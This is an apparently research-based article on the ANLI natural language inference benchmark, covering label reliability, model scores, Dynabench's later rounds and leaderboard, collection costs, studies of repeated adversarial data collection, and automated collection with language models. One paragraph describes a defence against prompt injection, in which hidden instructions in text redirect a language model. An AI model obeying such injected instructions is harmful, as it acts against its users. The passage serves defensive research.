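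Ordinary readers disagree with the labels more often than the linguist did. Nie and colleagues found that verifiers agreed with the writer's label 84% to 86% of the time, depending on the round. This is the closest figure to a human score, but it's a poor substitute. The verifiers helped decide which examples stayed in the dataset, which raises their agreement. They were also crowdworkers paid to check other people's sentences, and a careful reader might do better. The linguist's figures suggest this, but the linguist was explaining labels the dataset already had, and accepting a label is easier than choosing one unprompted.

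The two sources give a rough range for how much of Grok 4.7's 22 points of error the labels could explain. If models fail only on the examples that the linguist found wrong or ambiguous, the best possible score is about 94%, and the labels account for around 6 of the 22 points. If the verifiers' agreement is the limit, the best possible score is about 85%, and the labels account for about 15 points. Even this generous assumption leaves about 7 points that the labels don't explain.

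Models may also lose points by reading more strictly or more loosely than the annotators did. Grok 4.7's results suggest this. It scored 71.8% on MNLI, 16 points below a small RoBERTa trained on the dataset, but 98.2% on the new problems written in MNLI's style. RoBERTa has probably learned where MNLI's annotators draw the line between neutral and the other labels, while Grok draws it elsewhere. This is a more plausible explanation than Grok being worse at inference. Similarly, Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's answers that MNLI marks as wrong and found that all 40 left some room for interpretation.

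Nobody has published the same analysis for ANLI, but it also has borderline cases. A model that takes "some" in the logician's sense gets the problem about Greg's survey answers wrong. Extra training on ANLI data alone raised Qwen2.5-32B's scores on SNLI and MNLI as well as on ANLI, by 5.2 points on SNLI and 3.8 on MNLI. Part of the improvement could come from learning the annotators' habits, but better reasoning would also raise the scores, and the results don't separate the two.

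A general inability to draw inferences is the least likely explanation for low ANLI scores. On the new problems without clues, all eight language models scored between 93% and 98%, including those that did little better than RoBERTa on ANLI. But these problems were much easier than ANLI's, because the contexts were single sentences and nobody had selected the problems for fooling a model. The researchers also kept only problems on which every volunteer agreed with the intended label, a stricter rule than ANLI's. The models can therefore do ordinary inference, but these results don't establish whether they can do the harder kind that ANLI often demands.

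Some evidence suggests that models often can't make the inferences ANLI tests, or couldn't until recently. In Miralles-González and colleagues' results, the compressed 7-billion, 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 averaged 59.8%, 64.6% and 72.2% on ANLI before any extra training. If bad labels caused most of the errors, larger models would have stopped improving sooner. So a score in the seventies probably still reflects a fair number of real mistakes. At 85% or above, it would be hard to tell whether a better score meant better inference or closer agreement with the annotators, unless someone relabelled the test sets.

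### Uses today

Researchers still use ANLI as a test, especially for small or unusual models. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026) includes Round 2 among its benchmarks. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) describes a system that converts each text into a graph of simple statements and classifies only the graph. The system scores lower than a model that reads the text, by 1.9 points on SNLI and 9 to 14 on ANLI, so ANLI depends far more on details that the graphs lose. Adding 600,000 training pairs from MNLI and FEVER improved the ANLI score by only 0.6 points.

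ANLI's other main use is as training data. Miralles-González and colleagues used Round 3 for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to the same problem and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. If every answer is right, the model learns nothing, so most of the effort spent on easy datasets is wasted. The researchers therefore kept only the training problems that a smaller Qwen model had got wrong. Scores rose even though such a filter also tends to select mislabelled examples, and ANLI's partly unchecked training sets contain some.

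More often, ANLI is part of the training data for a small entailment classifier that others download and build into their own systems. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) uses such classifiers to defend language models against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. It compares two versions of Microsoft's DeBERTa, with 184 million and 435 million parameters, both trained on a mixture that included ANLI, and a BART model trained on MNLI. All three worked about equally well, so the defence doesn't seem to depend on ANLI's harder examples.

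## What did Dynabench take from ANLI, and does collecting more rounds work?

Nie and colleagues meant ANLI's three rounds to start a longer process, which they called a "moving post". Each round would be harder than the last, so models would never exhaust the benchmark. In September 2020 Facebook launched Dynabench, a website for running such rounds, and used ANLI as the starting material for one of its four opening tasks. That task seems never to have completed another round. Researchers have since tested the method elsewhere. In the longest experiment, many rounds produced better training data than ordinary collection, at about twice the cost per example, but showed no benefit on texts outside the training data.

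### What Round 4 changed

The other tasks at launch were question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Yixin Nie and Mohit Bansal, who co-wrote the ANLI paper, set up the NLI task, according to Facebook AI (2021). Anyone with a web browser could write an example and see at once whether the model got it wrong. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) argues that how easily people fool a model is a better sign of its quality than its score on a fixed test. It also argues that the process "cannot saturate", which is true only as long as people can still find mistakes.

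Kiela and colleagues describe three changes in Round 4. The contexts came from a more diverse set of Wikipedia's featured articles. Writers targeted a pair of models with different architectures, whereas Rounds 2 and 3 had used only RoBERTa. Writers also explained separately why their label was correct and why the model might have failed, which ANLI had not asked them to do.

### How far did it get?

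Kiela and colleagues (2021) count 170,294 NLI examples over four rounds. They give no separate count for Round 4, but ANLI's three rounds contain 169,265 examples, so Round 4 had probably produced only about 1,000 by then.

The paper also gives a verified error rate of 33.24% for the NLI task, which is hard to reconcile with ANLI's 9.52% across its three rounds. Even if every new example had fooled the target, the rate for all four rounds would be only about 10%. The paper doesn't explain the figure. The figure may cover Round 4 alone, since 342 errors would be 33.24% of 1,029 examples, the exact difference between the two counts. But about one in ten percentages with two decimal places would match some whole number of errors out of 1,029, so the match is only modest support.

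If that reading is right, people fooled the new pair of models about four times as often as crowdworkers had fooled the target in Round 3. The increase may be due to who was writing the examples rather than to weaker models, since Dynabench was open to everyone, and Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to find far more errors than crowdworkers did.

There is no public record of a finished Round 4. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) still called ANLI an ongoing Dynabench project. But the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, lists three rounds, and so do lecture slides by Potts, an author of the Dynabench paper. By Thrush and colleagues' count, Dynabench had hosted 24 tasks and 38 rounds of collection, with 559,229 examples, so lack of activity on the platform doesn't explain why no finished Round 4 is on record.

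### The leaderboard and the move to MLCommons

Dynabench also ranked models. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a system to which researchers submitted their models instead of reporting their own scores. The system ran every model on the same data and virtual hardware, so it could also test old models on new datasets.

It measured performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. For fairness, it swapped names and gendered words in the test problems, such as "he" for "they", and checked whether the model's answer stayed the same. For robustness, it did the same with typing errors and small paraphrases. It then combined the five measures into a "Dynascore":

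Dynascore = sum of (weight × measure ÷ exchange rate)

The exchange rate estimates how much of a measure, such as gigabytes of saved memory, model builders give up for one more point of performance. Dividing each measure by its exchange rate puts all five in the same units. By default, performance had half the weight and the other four measures had an eighth each, but users could change the weights and see how the ranking changed.

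DeBERTa had the highest Dynascore in the first NLI ranking, at 38.83, just ahead of RoBERTa at 38.61. BERT scored 36.36. A baseline that always gave the same label scored the maximum of 100 for both fairness and robustness, because changing the input never changed its answer, but its poor performance kept its Dynascore at 22.78.

The NLI ranking was less dynamic than its name suggests. It used SNLI, MNLI and ANLI's three rounds, which all predate Dynabench. The score did not include how often people fooled each model, the measure that the launch announcement had promoted, though Ma and colleagues hoped to add it.

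Facebook later handed the platform to MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs the MLPerf tests of machine-learning hardware. MLCommons formed a working group for Dynabench and planned to use the platform for DataPerf, a set of competitions on dataset quality. It later merged the two projects into one group. As of July 2025, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page listed plans to support existing tasks, add three new ones a year and find sustainable funding. None of these announcements mentions the NLI task, and the public record doesn't show what happened to it.

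### What an example costs

An ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and validate, compared with $0.50 for a validated SNLI example and $0.64 for MNLI, according to figures Kiela and colleagues obtained from the datasets' creators. Adversarial collection costs more because many attempts fail to fool the model and the successful ones need checking. Kiela and colleagues expected the cost to rise as models improved, and described the method as a bet that each example would be worth more. They wrote that the extra cost "could turn out to be a bargain" if adversarial datasets lasted longer as benchmarks.

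ANLI has lasted longer as a test than SNLI, on which models passed 90% within about four years. It did so with only its original three rounds, so this doesn't show that further rounds would have been worth paying for.

### Do hard examples crowd out ordinary ones?

The main objection to the method is that it may not cover the whole task. Bowman and Dahl argue that selecting a model's errors is "mode-seeking", meaning that it gathers examples around particular weaknesses. For example, if the target model handled negation well, the test may not reveal that a later model handles it badly. They think a clear gain on a good benchmark should carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task, and a test with such gaps can't guarantee this.

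They do see a use for human attackers. Researchers could keep an ordinary benchmark and hold occasional competitions to compare how hard several systems are to fool. Each system would face attacks aimed at its own weaknesses.

A test made of hard examples can also be much smaller if its labels are reliable, an advantage that Bowman and Dahl acknowledge. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many test examples as detecting one from 80% to 81%.

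Kiela and colleagues accept that poor coverage is a risk. They also worry about a cycle in which writers concentrate on one weakness while newer models lose abilities gained in earlier rounds. They therefore propose testing models on every past round as well as on good ordinary datasets, and training them on a mixture of adversarial and ordinary data. Bartolo and colleagues had earlier found that, in question answering, training on adversarial data alone hurt performance on ordinary questions, while training on both kinds did not.

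Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested the effect on training more directly. They randomly assigned workers to write questions either to fool a model or with no model involved. Various models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a diverse set of tests from other domains.

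This study is stronger evidence about the method than ANLI's own training experiment. When Nie and colleagues replaced SNLI and MNLI examples with ANLI ones, they also changed the length and source of the contexts, so using a target model wasn't the only difference. Random assignment avoids this problem, but the study covered a different task and only one round of collection, so it doesn't show whether more rounds would help.

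### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran the longest test of repeated collection, with twenty rounds. That many rounds at ANLI's scale would have been too expensive, so they used only ten paragraphs as contexts. The paragraphs came from old books on Project Gutenberg and covered subjects such as the physics of sound, yellow fever experiments and the life of Michael Faraday. The task was also simpler than ANLI's, with only two labels, entailed or not entailed.

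The researchers collected data in three ways at the same time, with different workers for each:

- **No model:** workers wrote hypotheses in the ordinary way.
- **Static model:** workers tried to fool a RoBERTa-Large model that stayed the same for all twenty rounds.
- **Dynamic model:** workers began with the same RoBERTa, but the researchers retrained it on the new data after every round.

Each method produced 550 hypotheses a round. Other workers labelled each hypothesis without seeing the writer's label, and the researchers kept the hypothesis if all three labels agreed, or if four out of five did after a disagreement. They then trained a fresh copy of the original RoBERTa on each method's data.

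The final test contained about 980 problems on the same ten paragraphs. Three of the researchers and five outside specialists wrote them without trying to fool a model, so the test's design didn't favour either adversarial method. Individual crowdworkers got 93.2% right.

Ordinary collection gave better results for the first four rounds, but then levelled off while the adversarial methods kept improving. By round 20, training on dynamic data gave 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary data. The best model trained on dynamic data scored 84.4%, which implies about 79% for ordinary data. Dynamic collection also beat the static method, and both differences were statistically significant.

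The early rounds may help to explain why short studies are often disappointing. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a small set of difficult, varied examples is hard for a model to learn from, whereas a large one covers more of the task. Their data support the part about variety:

| | No model | Static model | Dynamic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses kept | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
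| Different pairs of adjacent words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Accuracy of a hypothesis-only model | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share of the more common label | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |

The dynamic hypotheses were longer and more varied, and their grammar became more complex over the rounds. This suggests that adversarial writing doesn't have to narrow a dataset. The evidence that it reduces annotation artefacts is weaker. A hypothesis-only model did almost six points worse on the dynamic data than on the ordinary data, but the dynamic labels were also more evenly balanced. The model beat always guessing the more common label by about 15 points on the dynamic data and 17 on the ordinary data.

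The dynamic examples cost about twice as much each. Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value, because ordinary collection had stopped producing much improvement. But some of the advantage was specific to RoBERTa. A different model, ALBERT, scored 83.1% when trained on ordinary data, 84.6% on static data and 85.8% on dynamic data. It made 16% fewer errors with dynamic data than with ordinary data, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa.

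The gains were also limited to the ten paragraphs. On MNLI and on HANS, a test of whether models rely on overlapping words, all three methods were about as accurate as the RoBERTa model they started from. The experiment shows that many rounds can teach a model more about texts it has trained on, but not that they make it better at inference in general.

Wallace and colleagues hope that more contexts would produce the wider benefit, but testing this with as many examples per context would be expensive. They collected about 700 verified examples per paragraph, whereas ANLI has about 15 training examples for each of its nearly 11,000 contexts. Collecting 700 for every ANLI context would take about 7.5 million examples, or $7.5 million at ANLI's price. A model might need far fewer if what it learned from one context helped with others, but the results on MNLI and HANS show no sign of this yet.

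### Why progress can stall

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) prove that progress can stop after three rounds even in favourable conditions. They assume that every label is correct and that a perfect model exists. In each round, developers find a model whose error rate on the current data is at most a small ε. Writers can then sample from all the problems this model gets wrong, and the organisers mix those errors with the original data and the errors from earlier rounds. The final answer to each problem is the models' majority vote.

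Suppose ε is 1% and the original data represent the task well. The first model gets at most 1% of problems wrong. Half of the second model's training data consists of those errors, so if its overall error rate is at most 1%, it can miss at most 2% of them. The two models are therefore both wrong on at most 0.02% of all problems. The same reasoning limits how many errors a third model can share with each of them. A majority vote of the three is wrong only where at least two models are wrong, which in this example is at most 0.11% of problems. In general, three rounds reduce the error from around ε to around ε².

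Further rounds may not reduce the error any more, because the models can forget what they learned from earlier ones. As the mixture grows, each earlier set of errors makes up less of it. If the mixture has a hundred equal parts, a model can get one part entirely wrong and still have an overall error rate of 1%. Shirali and colleagues show that, for any number of rounds and any weighting of the parts, there are tasks on which the error can remain around ε², provided the models are flexible enough.

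This is a worst case, so not every benchmark will necessarily stall after three rounds. But the researchers found in simulations on two popular datasets that the limit may also matter in practice. The result is compatible with Wallace and colleagues' twenty rounds. A theoretical round exposes every kind of mistake the model makes, while the 550 hypotheses in a real round expose only some of them, so twenty real rounds may equal far fewer theoretical ones. Wallace and colleagues stopped at twenty because their models' performance was beginning to level off.

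Wrong or disputed labels also become a bigger problem as a model improves. The model makes fewer real mistakes, so bad labels account for more of its apparent errors and a growing share of the new data. ANLI showed signs of this, since verifiers confirmed a smaller share of the apparent errors after Round 1. Verification removes many of the bad labels, but as their share grows, it also discards more of the writers' work.

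Shirali and colleagues also propose a design with lower error, in which organisers run several of these benchmarks, combine the resulting models and start another benchmark from the combination. With two levels, this reduces the error to around ε³. But it is much more complicated to run, and the NLI task on Dynabench apparently didn't complete another round even of the simple design.

### Replacing the writers with language models

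Language models could make extra rounds much cheaper. *VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole loop. A Llama 4 model is given a context and a few solved examples, and writes a new hypothesis. If the target model, a small RoBERTa trained on SNLI, gets it wrong, three other language models check the label, and the researchers keep the example only if all three agree with it. They then retrain the target on a mixture of old and new examples and repeat the process.

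They report that the target's accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI, from 54.7% to 72.0% on MNLI and from 75.0% to 81.0% on ANLI. The ANLI figures are doubtful. Nie and colleagues' larger RoBERTa, trained on both SNLI and MNLI, scored only 31.1% on ANLI's test sets, so a smaller one trained on SNLI alone should not start at 75%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The gain on SNLI is more believable, but it is weak evidence of improvement on harder problems.

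Automatic checking also tends to discard problems that are difficult for language models, because three such models must agree on every label. The method could still produce useful training data for a smaller model, but it is poorly suited to building a test for the strongest models.
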